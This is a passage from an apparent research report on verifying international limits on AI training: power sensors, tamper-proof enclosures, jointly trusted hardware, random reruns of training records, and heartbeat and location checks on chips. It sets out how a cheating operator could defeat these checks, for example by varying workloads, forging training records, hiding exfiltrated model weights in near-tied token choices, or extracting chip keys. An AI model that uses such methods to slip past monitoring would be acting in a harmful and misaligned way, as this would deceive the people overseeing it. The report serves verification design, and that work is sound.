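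They then tested eight ways of hiding training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector, hiding training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, this method required 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model, which would stretch a 29-day run to between 56 and 106 days.

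These results apply to a run that dominates its site. In the simulation, the main run accounts for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. Four smaller training runs, at about 1.25% each, are part of the background whether or not the main run is present. A forbidden run that used 1% of every site would therefore resemble the background that the detector is designed to ignore. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that the meter detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would set it off.

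Sensors on individual chips could detect the 1%, since every chip in the run would have its own reading. The Prover might respond by using 1% of every chip's time, or about 14 minutes a day. Kimpson tested a similar trick, in which training alternated with declared inference, and the monitor caught all 188 episodes after a median of three seconds. But it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a million sensors would produce 2.7 million false alarms a day. The Verifier could perhaps ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when thousands of chips trigger them together, but this would need testing on a real cluster.

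### Compared with trusting the chip

The main advantage of external devices is that states could use them sooner. They could put meters on existing data centres without replacing any accelerators, while chips with built-in guarantees would take years to replace existing ones. An intermediate option is to add a guarantee processor to an existing accelerator. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready to install after less than two years of design and testing.

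External devices lose some of this advantage when they must be more precise. Baker and colleagues expect that keeping errors small may require a sensor or tap for every chip, so millions of devices would have to be made and installed. Measuring each chip's power accurately might also require altering the server. One sensor per rack would be far cheaper but less accurate. Baker and colleagues conclude that external devices suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing, probably in the early years of a treaty. On-chip records could eventually be more exact, if the states could trust them.

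Secure accelerators can encrypt the data they send one another, which protects the Prover's models but makes the traffic unreadable to a network tap. The Prover could share the keys with analysis computers that its own staff supervise, or switch the encryption off and lose some protection. Power sensors avoid this problem because they measure electricity use and don't need to read the traffic.

A tap near the chips poses the greatest risk of spying because it handles the model itself, but even a power or electromagnetic sensor poses some risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure and parameters of neural networks from such signals. To limit the risk, the states could keep the sensors off the internet and have inspectors read the logs on site while the Prover's staff watch, as in nuclear inspections. They could also use sensors that record less often. Gargiulo and Kulp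 found that recording 256 times less often barely affected their classifier, so the Verifier could probably give up most of the detail a spy would want.

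## Building devices that both rivals can trust

Whichever side builds the guarantee processors, the sensors and their enclosures, the other side will distrust them. Suppose an American data centre must install a monitoring device. If an American company builds it, China, as the Verifier, will fear that it reports only half the true operation count. If a Chinese company builds it, the United States, as the Prover, will fear that it sends copies of models to Beijing or shuts the data centre down in a crisis. A device that both sides can trust has to prevent false readings without enabling spying or sabotage.

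The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed avoids this problem for network traffic because each state can check the cables with its own equipment. But a guarantee processor works inside a sealed enclosure, where neither state can observe it directly, so the states need another reason to trust it.

### Thirty years of nuclear information barriers

Nuclear arms control has the same problem. Before a warhead is dismantled, inspectors want to measure its radiation to confirm that it is real, but the full measurement would reveal how the weapon is built. An *information barrier* is a device that takes the measurement and shows only "pass" or "fail". The weapon's owner must be sure that nothing else leaks, and the inspector must be sure that the result is genuine. A researcher quoted in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) warns that an owner who builds the machine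 and controls the room can make it show a green light at will.

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) review the main attempts to build radiation measurement systems that both sides can trust. For the Trilateral Initiative between Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, American researchers built a system that measured six properties of an object. Four computers collected the data and a fifth combined them. A later American system used one computer running a version of Windows XP, which would be very hard to check for hidden functions.

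The UK–Norway Initiative, launched in 2007, was the first such project to include a state without nuclear weapons. One prototype detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapon material, and another was designed to measure the ratio of two types of plutonium. The partners used a simple 8-bit processor and published the software and circuit diagrams. The project showed that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state could develop a barrier together, although the UK and Norway were allies.

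Even so, Kütt and Glaser conclude that no barrier has satisfied both an owner and an inspector. The inspector may need to examine the machine after it has measured a warhead, which is when the owner least wants anyone to open it.

Their own prototype uses an Apple IIe home computer and its 6502 processor, a 1970s design with only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have mapped the processor's whole circuit. The chip's designers could not have known that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they are unlikely to have hidden a suitable backdoor in it.

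The prototype records the gamma rays from a trusted reference object, sorts them into 12 energy ranges, and does the same for the object under inspection. For each range, it adds (M − T)²/T to a score, where T is the reference object's count and M is the inspected object's count. For example, if T is 1,000 and M is 1,100, the score rises by 10. The object passes if its total score is below an agreed threshold.

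Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt source 150 times, then repeated this with a weak caesium source added. The scores for the two sets were clearly separate. Kütt and Glaser expect an inspection to take two or three minutes, but they have not tested the device on a warhead. The supply chain also remains a problem, because the 6502 is still in production and an owner could pass off an altered new chip as an old one. To rule this out, they suggest X-raying the chip or proving its age.

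Measuring a warhead is much simpler than monitoring an AI accelerator. The warhead stays the same, the inspection takes minutes, and the answer is a single yes or no. An accelerator's monitor has to work for years, receive software updates and process data at very high speed. Even if a 6502 running at 1 MHz could handle a byte per clock cycle, it would need 28 hours to process one second of traffic from a 100 GB/s link. The monitor therefore needs modern chips, which neither state can check as fully as a 6502.

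### Five ways to share the work

The guarantee processor described earlier is part of FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), the most developed proposal for AI chips. Aarne and Petrie discuss five ways for rivals to build parts that both can trust. The last column of the table assumes the device can disable the accelerator.

| Approach | Backdoor it blocks | What remains | Who could shut the chips down |
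|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt an open design | One that reviewers can find in the plans | Subtle weaknesses and changes made in the factory | Whoever signs the software updates |
| Design jointly from scratch | One that a state's engineers cannot justify to the other's | Shared mistakes and changes made in the factory | Whoever signs the software updates |
| Two processors that must agree | False readings by either bloc's processor | Flaws common to both, or in the part that compares them | Either bloc, if its processor disagrees |
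| Nested enclosures | A secret way through one bloc's enclosure | An attack that gets through both | Either bloc, through a false tamper alarm |
| Each side encloses the other's chips | A secret way in that the Prover built for itself | Spying or sabotage by the enclosure's maker | The rival that made the enclosure |

*Open designs* are the quickest to adopt. Aarne and Petrie mention OpenTitan and Caliptra, two published designs for roots of trust, and seL4, a small operating-system core. Small designs also make mathematical proof practical. *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (Tan, Fisseha and colleagues, 2023) studies a small circuit that decrypts data, computes on it and encrypts the result. The paper proves that no program can make the circuit leak its secrets through its digital outputs or timing, and its method caught the bugs in four deliberately flawed versions. The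 proof doesn't cover physical tampering, leaks through power use or electromagnetic emissions, or whether a factory built the circuit as designed.

Publishing a design may not be enough to convince a suspicious state. According to Aarne and Petrie, some people have speculated that the US National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Anyone could read these standards, but it was hard to tell why their designers had chosen certain numbers. In a *joint design*, engineers from each state would have to justify every such choice to the other side and could replace any number that nobody could explain.

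The states could also run the agreed design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne note that an FPGA's regular structure may make it easier to inspect. Its users can also choose between different layouts of the same logic, so a factory would struggle to place a hardware Trojan where it would be useful. bunniestudios' *Evaluating Precursor’s Hardware Security* adds that users can patch an FPGA if someone finds a flaw in the underlying chip, which they cannot do with a fixed processor.

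In the *two processors* design, each bloc makes one processor to the same specification, and the device accepts a result only if both processors produce it. If one reports 5 × 10^20 operations and the other 10^21, the device doesn't issue a certificate. The processors have to compare their results before signing because their keys differ, so their signatures would never match. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this redundancy might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. For a million accelerators at $30,000 each, the increase would be $1.5 billion.

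The majority vote among three processors described earlier does not work for two rivals without a neutral party, because whichever bloc made two of the processors would control the result. The rivals therefore need two processors, one from each bloc, that must agree, which means either bloc can stop the system. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that adding processors may increase the risk of sabotage by a compromised one.

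The states can reduce this risk by using the processors only to keep records. When the processors disagree, the device would log both results and withhold the certificate while the accelerator kept working. The Verifier would lose the power to block a forbidden run, but the illustrative treaty requires only detection. The logs matter because the Verifier could build its processor to create false disagreements that make an honest Prover look guilty. Faults would also cause some disagreements. If each accelerator had one such disagreement every ten years, a million accelerators would have about 270 a day.

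The part that compares the results also needs protection, since someone who controls it could make two different numbers appear to match. Aarne and Petrie suggest *nested enclosures*, one made by each bloc. A Prover that knew a secret way through its own enclosure would still have to get through its rival's. But two layers make cooling and repairs harder, and either layer could raise a false alarm.

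In the fifth approach, *each side encloses the other's chips*. China would build the enclosures for American accelerators, and the United States would build those for Chinese ones, so each would have a strong reason to make its enclosures hard to open. The enclosure's maker might leave itself a way in, but it would need access to the chips to use it. Its inspectors might get that access, so the Prover's staff should handle the enclosures while the inspectors watch. Aarne and Petrie would not use this approach for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw there could let the maker restrict its rival's chips.

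The states can choose a different approach for each part. Aarne and Petrie think existing designs may be good enough for the guarantee processor's logic and software, which experts can check after the fact. They favour close collaboration on the enclosure, because physical security is harder to prove. For the illustrative case, a sensible combination would be an open processor design that each bloc manufactures separately, inside an enclosure that they design together.

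### Detecting intrusion without overheating the chip

Tamper sensors are slow and expensive to develop, so designers rarely build them into every chip in a device and instead put the whole device in a secure enclosure, according to *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning*.

The walls of such an enclosure can contain a fine mesh of conducting wires. Drilling or cutting changes the mesh's electrical properties, which a circuit inside measures continuously. A battery keeps the circuit running when the main power is off. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, or unusual voltages and temperatures. Petrie and Aarne also describe using radio waves to detect changes inside the enclosure, but the prototype they cite had been tested only with metal probes.

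When the circuit detects an intrusion, it erases the secret keys, so the device can no longer sign attestations. The enclosure could also work without a battery by deriving its key from the mesh's electrical properties, so damaging the mesh would destroy the key. But generating the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so Petrie and Aarne suggest combining this method with active sensors.

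Some designs go further and destroy the accelerator. The BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reported mixed test results and left safety and permit questions for later work. A treaty that only verifies limits doesn't need to destroy accelerators. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the response remotely.

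AI accelerators are difficult to enclose because they produce so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. If the enclosure passes between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. Ordinary plastic film would not work, because even if it were 0.1 mm thick and covered 16 square centimetres, the chip would have to be about 375 °C hotter than the plate to push 1,200 watts through it.

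The enclosure could surround both the chip and its cooling plate instead, but then the heat needs another way out. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a probe. In a liquid-cooled server, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no pipe would have to carry liquid through the wall.

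Repairs also limit the size of the enclosure. At the rate used earlier, about 470 failures a day for a million chips, an enclosure with eight accelerators would have a 75% chance of at least one failure in a year. One with 72 would average one failure a month. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but breaking into one gives an attacker access to more chips.

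Many failures need only a restart, which does not require opening the enclosure. If one in ten failures were permanent, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators would lose about six of them over five years. The operator could install spare chips from the start. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be easier in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's systems, where each chip connects to its neighbours and a failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

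Products for AI chips are at an early stage. Cankaya and colleagues cite Happel's work on tamper-proof enclosures at the company TamperSec. According to a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong, TamperSec's product prevents changes to AI chips at the nanometre scale. The advertisement includes no test results, so the states should treat this as a goal until independent teams have tried to break in.

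### Watching the factory

Even if the joint design is perfect, both rivals need assurance that factories build it unaltered. Aarne and Petrie propose putting representatives of each bloc in every participating factory, supported by cameras, access controls and background checks on staff. Manufacturing machines could be locked to the approved design, so that making a different one would need authorisation from an international body. Two rivals could instead require authorisation from both states.

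An organisation other than the manufacturer would then test every guarantee processor. If the Prover could choose where its chips went, it could send altered ones to a test site that it had compromised, so Aarne and Petrie would assign them at random. The size of each shipment also matters. Suppose there are two test sites, one of them compromised, and the Prover has altered 800 chips:

- If all 800 travel together, they have a 50% chance of going to the compromised site.
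- If they travel in eight separately assigned lots of 100, the chance that every lot goes there is 1 in 256.
- If each chip is assigned separately, the chance that all of them go there is effectively zero.

Devices would travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging. Aarne and Petrie would also put about one in 1,000 finished devices through much harsher tests. Testers would feed each sampled device unexpected inputs, check that its tamper response works, and image some of the chips in detail. If 1,000 devices had been altered, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With the 800 altered devices in the illustrative case, the chance is 55%, so the states would need a larger sample or strong evidence from the other checks.

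Delivering devices to customers at random is another safeguard, because a Prover that has corrupted one batch cannot be sure of receiving it. Aarne and Petrie also propose publishing the oversight procedures and rewarding outside teams, including intelligence agencies, for finding ways around them. Secrecy would achieve little, because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which already know the procedures.

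These measures would expose the factory's methods to a rival. Keeping the trusted parts small might reduce this problem, since the states could perhaps make them in older factories with fewer valuable secrets. Each bloc could also make its own processor in private, and the device could compare the two processors' readings to expose false ones. The blocs could then focus their joint oversight on the enclosure and the part that compares the readings.

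### Updates that need both states' consent

Anyone who can change the software on their own can undo all of this work. Each device should hold two public keys, one for each state, and accept an update only with valid signatures from both. Each state would keep its own private key. Before signing, both would build the update from the same published code and check that they got the same file. Each device should also refuse any version older than its current one, so nobody can bring back a flaw an update has fixed.

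Petrie and Aarne suggest different approval rules for different kinds of update. In the illustrative treaty, the states could agree in advance on a quick procedure for fixing security flaws and a slower one for changing the training limit. Any change to the approval rules should also need both signatures. Each state would need a secure backup of its private key, because losing the key would block every future update.

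The main danger is deadlock over software updates. Petrie and colleagues propose that a device could stop its accelerator unless it regularly installs an update, perhaps every three months. This would keep the software current, but if both states had to sign each update, either could shut down every accelerator under the treaty within three months by refusing. A shutdown might hurt one state more than the other, and the state that depended less on those accelerators would have the stronger bargaining position.

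Without a deadline, a deadlock over an update would leave flawed software in use. A state that knew how to exploit a flaw would then have a reason to block the repair. Aarne and Petrie's options for such disputes include extending the life of existing software and falling back on a basic set of rules. They also consider letting a large majority of states approve updates, but with only two states, both would still have to agree.

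If a treaty only verifies limits, the accelerators could keep running during a deadlock. Their certificates would include the software version, and after an agreed date the Verifier could stop accepting certificates from outdated versions. The Prover could continue its work but would have to account for it by other means, such as power readings and extra inspections. Either state could still disrupt verification by refusing to sign, but it could not shut down its rival's AI industry.

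## Rerunning declared work on computers both sides secure

A signed certificate or a power reading may show that chips were busy, but the Verifier must also check the Prover's account of what they were doing. The most direct test is to repeat the work and see whether the result matches the declared one. Repeating everything would take as much computing as the Prover used, so the Verifier repeats only a random sample.

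### Testing a training record

Take the declared run from earlier, in which 10,000 accelerators spent 20 days training a model with 100 billion parameters. At 0.6 seconds per step, it had about 2.9 million steps. The test works like this:

1. *Saving.* During training, the Prover regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the half-trained model. It also keeps the code, the settings and the training data in the order used.
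2. *Committing.* The Prover gives the Verifier a hash of every file, so it can't change the record later.
3. *Choosing.* Only then does the Verifier pick segments at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
4. *Rerunning.* The Prover sends the files for those segments to a *trusted cluster*, a small set of computers that both sides secure. The cluster checks the hashes, loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the training up to the later one.
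5. *Comparing.* The cluster reports whether its result is close enough to the declared checkpoint.

The spacing of the checkpoints determines the cost. The table assumes a trusted cluster of 128 similar chips, 12 bytes of saved data per parameter and the drive prices used for the gateway. If 1% of the segments are false, the Verifier needs to rerun 299 randomly chosen segments for a 95% chance of including at least one false one.

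| Steps between checkpoints | Storage | Cost of drives | Time to rerun one segment | Time to rerun 299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 petabytes | €62,000 | 13 hours | 162 days |
| 100 | 35 petabytes | €620,000 | 1.3 hours | 16 days |
| 10 | 350 petabytes | €6.2 million | 8 minutes | 39 hours |

Saving every 100 steps, or once a minute, looks like a reasonable compromise. Saving every six seconds would probably slow the training.

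The Verifier can test inference in the same way, by rerunning a random sample of users' requests to check whether the Prover has labelled forbidden training as inference. Rerunning an answer takes less compute than producing it, because a model writes one token at a time but the cluster can process the finished answer all at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this gives three to five times the throughput.

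A cryptographic proof that the work was correct could in theory replace rerunning it. But Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a single 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

The method comes from *proof-of-learning*, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model. In 2023, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* adapted it to agreements between states. In this version, each chip also pauses at random moments to log a hash of the part of the model in its memory. At Shavit's example rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, the 10,000 chips would log about 20,000 snapshots during the run. The Prover then has to supply a training record that leads to those snapshots, so it can't submit the record of a different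 run. This safeguard depends on the chip's software, which a colluding manufacturer could alter.

A record can pass a rerun and still be false, so Baker and colleagues require both that rerunning the record gives the declared results and that there is no practical way to produce such a record without doing the declared work. They draw on a 2023 study by Choi and colleagues for several of the forgeries and defences below.

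| Forgery | Why a random rerun may miss it | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Joining parts of different runs | Only the few joins are false | A cheap test of every segment for sudden jumps |
| Choosing the starting values or data order to reach a prepared result | Each segment reruns correctly | Random numbers that the Prover can't control |
| Misstating which data the model saw | The result may change very little | A test of whether each checkpoint has memorised its latest data |
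| Writing code that copies in a prepared result | The rerun copies it too | Limits on what training code may do |
| Padding a job with useless calculations | The result is correct, but the work took less time than claimed | A search for repeated jobs and calculations that affect nothing |

The limits on code can be quite strict. In ordinary training, each step calculates a *gradient*, which shows how to change every parameter to reduce the model's errors. Baker and colleagues would accept only code that fits this pattern:

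new parameters = old parameters + u(gradients so far)

Here u is a simple function, perhaps under 10,000 characters long, which is too short to hide a finished model. The Verifier can also calculate the gradients with its own code. The Prover would then control only the part that processes the data and measures the errors. It would have to smuggle its prepared result through that part, so the Verifier could concentrate its review there.

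One of these defences, a random data order, is impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in many forms of reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that experimental tests have been limited and that nobody has proved the defences complete, so a new forgery might get past them all.

### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 to get 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

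An accelerator divides large sums among many circuits, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it is handling. Some models also send each token to one of several specialised parts, and the choice can depend on other users' requests. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a model gave 80 different answers when run 1,000 times on the same prompt with deliberate randomness turned off.

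Differences can build up during training because each step starts from the previous step's result. Rerunning short segments limits this, since each rerun starts from the Prover's own checkpoint.

The Verifier has to tolerate differences between the original results and the rerun that arise without cheating, but a cheating Prover can use this tolerance to hide information. If the comparison ignored the last bit of each parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters could carry 12.5 gigabytes of hidden data. During inference, the Prover can hide information by steering the choice between almost equally likely tokens, as in the gateway example.

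### How far recent work has narrowed the gap

Much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the random choice of tokens. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a Verifier that knows the seed can repeat the choices. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched when they reran the work with the same seed. With 300 tokens, their test could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

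Smaller changes were harder to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from two types of Nvidia GPU, the standard test missed the smallest changes in one of the three models. The test detected them when both sides used the same type of GPU and the same software. A different way of combining the scores also helped.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method, which classifies each token as safe, suspicious or dangerous, to measure how much data a dishonest server could still hide. For one model, the method cut the capacity for hidden data to under 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, making a leak over 200 times slower. The maximum is about 17 bits per token, and 0.5% of that is roughly the 0.1 bits used in the gateway estimates. The false-alarm rate is unclear, since it is given as below 1% in the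 abstract and as 0.01% in the list of contributions.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested four models and found that false alarms were a serious problem. Between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model. An alarm that went off at the first token classed as dangerous flagged almost every honest sequence of 250 responses. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so this alarm was only one possible way to use their method.

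Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead keep a running score, which rises when suspicious mismatches are more common than in honest traffic and sets off an alarm if it gets too high. No honest sequence set off the alarm, and it caught every attacker that didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses. But a Prover runs its own servers and would know the seed, so it could choose to hide data only where tokens were nearly tied. Against that attack, the alarm worked well on two models at the higher leak rates but caught almost nothing on the other two.

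On one model, checking 250 responses never caught a leak of 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, the 200,000 GPUs in the gateway example could leak a 200 GB model in about 37 hours, compared with 11 hours at 0.1 bits. A Verifier could check far more responses, but this would help only if the leak caused more mismatches than the Verifier allows for honest traffic.

The better solution is to make reruns match exactly. Cankaya and colleagues report that many inference systems already produce identical results when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. The Prover would have to record all these details. They also cite software released in 2026 by the Chinese company DeepSeek that gives the same result however requests are grouped, reportedly with little loss of speed. Another option is to convert the model to whole numbers, whose sums don't depend on the order of addition.

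These detection experiments don't cover training, where the evidence is thinner. Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, so exact repetition is possible at large scale on at least some hardware. But GPUs often run faster if they can add numbers in any order, which can make results differ slightly between runs. In some of Choi and colleagues' training experiments, random hardware differences were small compared with the signs of cheating, but this doesn't show how a frontier run on thousands of GPUs would behave.

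### What a random sample can and cannot find

The 96% detection rate that Cankaya and colleagues report also follows from the sampling formula given earlier. When 0.1% of the records are false, the chance that 3,200 challenges all miss them is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%. The number of challenges stays the same whether the Prover has a million records or a trillion.

A forbidden run in the illustrative case takes up 0.08% of the year's chip time, so the Verifier would need 3,743 challenges for a 95% chance of detection. If each challenge covered one chip-day of work, a trusted cluster of 128 chips could finish them in 29 days. The Verifier should choose records in proportion to the chip time they cover. Otherwise, the Prover could put all its false claims into a few very large records. As with chip inspections, the Verifier would need more challenges if a rerun didn't always expose a false record.

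Challenges cannot find work that the Prover never recorded, however many there are. The Prover could run the forbidden training on 10,000 chips, report them as idle and submit accurate records for the other 990,000, and every rerun would match. Only compute accounting, which checks the records against separate evidence such as power readings or hardware counters, could reveal the unreported work.

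A state can also defeat this check by padding its records with more time than the work took and using the extra time for a forbidden run.

### A cluster with two sets of guards

The Verifier must be sure that the trusted cluster's results are genuine, and the Prover must be sure that its models stay inside. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the Verifier supply, guard and operate the computers, while the Prover controls an outer room around them. There, the Prover can block cables and radio signals, search people as they leave and check what appears on the screens. The Prover's guards might take bribes, but it already runs that risk in its own data centres.

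The secured computers only need to send out a "match" or "no match" for each challenge. For 3,743 challenges, that would take up less than 500 bytes, compared with 200 gigabytes for the model. The Verifier could still try to encode a short secret by falsifying some answers, but an honest Prover would notice, because it expects every answer to be "match" and could demand a second rerun of any that wasn't.

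The computers will hold the Prover's files after the test, so both sides should watch the destruction of any memory that could retain them. The Prover's territory is probably the best place for the cluster. If the Verifier's country hosted it, the police there could seize the models. The Prover could force its way into a cluster on its own territory, but the Verifier would know and could reject the results.

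Records of inference may include users' medical questions or classified documents. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting the records after a few days if the checks find nothing wrong, letting large customers keep their own, and exempting small customers. They estimate that storage would add about 0.01% to the cost of inference.

### Whose chips go inside

Exact reruns are easiest on the Prover's own chip model, but the Prover may have built that chip with a hardware Trojan that makes false records appear to match. The Verifier could use its own chips instead, after the Prover converted the code to run on them. Rounding differences between the two kinds of chip would then make the comparison less exact and leave more room to hide information.

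Software on trusted chips could also emulate the Prover's chip exactly, including its rounding. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating AI chips takes around 10,000 times as much computation as the original work. At that rate, a trusted cluster of 128 chips would need more than five days to repeat one 0.6-second training step. That might be fast enough for an occasional test of a tiny part of a run, but not for thousands of challenges.

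Cankaya and colleagues suggest using the same model of chip as the Prover without trusting it, by controlling what information reaches it. The cluster could give the chip the code, the data and the earlier checkpoint, but keep the declared result on a separate computer that the Verifier trusts. The chip could then fake a match only if the declared result reached it some other way, perhaps in a message hidden in the training data. Baker and colleagues add that the Verifier can use trusted processors and network equipment around the suspect chips.

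The most convincing arrangement for rivals would use both the Prover's chips and the Verifier's. The Verifier could take accelerators at random from the Prover's data centres, so that the Prover couldn't supply a specially altered batch, and use them for exact reruns. It would then repeat some of the same segments on its own chips. A Trojan in the Prover's chips could still falsify the exact result, but only by an amount small enough to pass as a rounding difference between the two kinds of chip.

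## Noticing when chips go dark

If the Prover reports 10,000 accelerators as broken and trains the forbidden model on them in another building, the trusted cluster has no record of that training to rerun. The Verifier's first clue would be that those chips had stopped responding.

### What silence can mean

A silent chip has five main explanations, which look the same at first:

- *Failure.* The chip has died, or has crashed and needs a restart.
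- *Repair.* Engineers have taken its server out of service. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied GPU errors on Delta, a university supercomputer, and describe one error that put a server out of action for 23 hours.
- *Network fault.* The chip works, but its messages don't get out. On the cluster described in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), failed network links made up 30% of hardware faults, leaving aside one very common GPU error.
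- *Secret facility.* The Prover has moved the chip to an undeclared building on its own territory.
- *Diversion.* The chip has gone to someone else, perhaps abroad.

A single missed message is not enough to tell why a chip went silent. Better evidence comes from how long the silence lasts, how many chips go silent together, and the data a chip sends if it comes back. This method cannot detect unregistered chips, because the Verifier never expects messages from them.

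### A heartbeat, step by step

A *heartbeat* is a periodic signed message showing that a chip is present and in its declared state. Suppose the Verifier wants one every hour:

1. The Verifier's computer sends the chip a *challenge*, a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip combines the challenge with its identity, the hash of its software and its counter readings. One counter numbers the replies. Others record how long the chip has been on, and how many operations it has done, since the last reply. An hour of full-time work in the illustrative case is about 1.4 × 10^18 operations.
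3. The chip signs all this with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The Verifier checks the signature and the challenge, confirms that the counters follow on from the previous reply, and rejects any answer that arrives after the time limit.

| Element | Fraud it blocks |
|---|---|
| Fresh challenge | Replaying answers recorded before the chip left |
| Signature | Answering from a machine that lacks the chip's key |
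| Counters | Hiding work done between replies, or hiding a gap |
| Time limit | Passing the challenge to a distant chip, or reloading the approved software before answering |

The counters are most useful after an interruption. If a broken cable cuts off a chip for three days, the count in its next reply shows whether it was idle or did 10^20 operations, and the Prover then has to match that work to a record. The counters can't show what a chip did if it never replies again.

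Heartbeats come from research on networks of small devices, such as sensors, that a stranger could pick up and tamper with. In *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (2017), one device sends every other device a new secret key in each period. A device that is offline for one period misses the key and can't rejoin. This scheme would suit accelerators badly, because it gives every chip the same secret and would expel any chip with an ordinary fault. *SAFE^d* (2019) uses random challenges and time limits instead, so the devices don't need synchronised clocks.

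*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024), a survey of such schemes, describes a more lenient rule, under which a device is suspected of having been physically attacked only if it has been missing for longer than a set time. This works if attacks take longer than innocent absences. That is doubtful for accelerators, since the WireTap researchers extracted a key from an Intel machine in 45 minutes, while a routine repair can take a day.

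Once the Prover has extracted a chip's key, the heartbeat is no longer evidence about the chip. An ordinary computer in the declared building could answer every challenge on time, with invented counter readings, while the real accelerator ran elsewhere. Repeated correct replies would not strengthen the evidence, because they all depend on the same key.

### What signal delay reveals about location

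The response time also limits how far away a chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply came from at most 1,500 km away. The Verifier can repeat the measurement from several *landmarks*, which are computers at known locations, and draw a circle around each with the maximum distance as its radius. The chip must be where the circles overlap.

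*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of this method against 11 false data-centre locations around the world. The delays ruled out nine of them and were consistent with the true site. One of the 169 landmarks that responded gave a physically impossible delay, apparently because its operator had registered the wrong location. The method discarded that landmark by looking for the position that fitted the most landmarks.

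This accuracy may be enough for export controls, where the question is often which country a chip is in. Avellar and Grunewald cite costs of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They add that Nvidia is developing a version that measures delays to its own servers. A Chinese Verifier could hardly rely on landmarks run by an American company. The method also provides no information about chips while they are in transit or in a warehouse.

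Rival states need to know whether a chip is in its declared building or in a secret one 50 km away. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so the extra 50 km adds only half a millisecond to a message's round trip. Each millisecond of uncertainty about how long the chip takes to sign its reply widens the circle in which it could be located by 150 km.

A state that controls its own networks can also exploit slow routes. Suppose the declared site is 1,000 km from a landmark and a message's round trip normally takes 15 milliseconds. Over a direct private fibre, a signal could travel 1,500 km each way in that time, so the Prover could move the chip 500 km further from the landmark and still answer on time.

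O'Gara and colleagues list private lines, tampering with landmarks, and help from internet providers among the possible attacks. They worry less about slow replies, because the Verifier can assume the worst about any chip whose delay doesn't rule out a forbidden location. But a state could slow all its traffic and blame congestion, leaving the Verifier with a million inconclusive readings.

A jointly guarded landmark inside the data centre would remove most of this slack. If the chip can sign a reply within 0.2 milliseconds, that reply would place it within 30 km of the landmark. But a Verifier with enough access to install the landmark could also send someone to look at the chips. Scher and Thiergart find remote checks attractive mainly because they avoid such visits and reveal only a chip's general location. They warn that an extracted key would defeat these checks too.

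### Sites that stay offline

Some data centres, especially military ones, will not allow an outside connection. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how location checks could work there. Heartbeats have the same problem, and the states can work around it in three ways.

| Method | How it works | When the Verifier learns of a silence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed log | Each chip records its own activity, and inspectors read the log | At the next visit | A missing chip takes its log with it |
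| Local collector | A jointly secured computer on site sends the challenges and stores the replies | At the next visit, or daily if it may send out a short report | The Prover could attack the collector |
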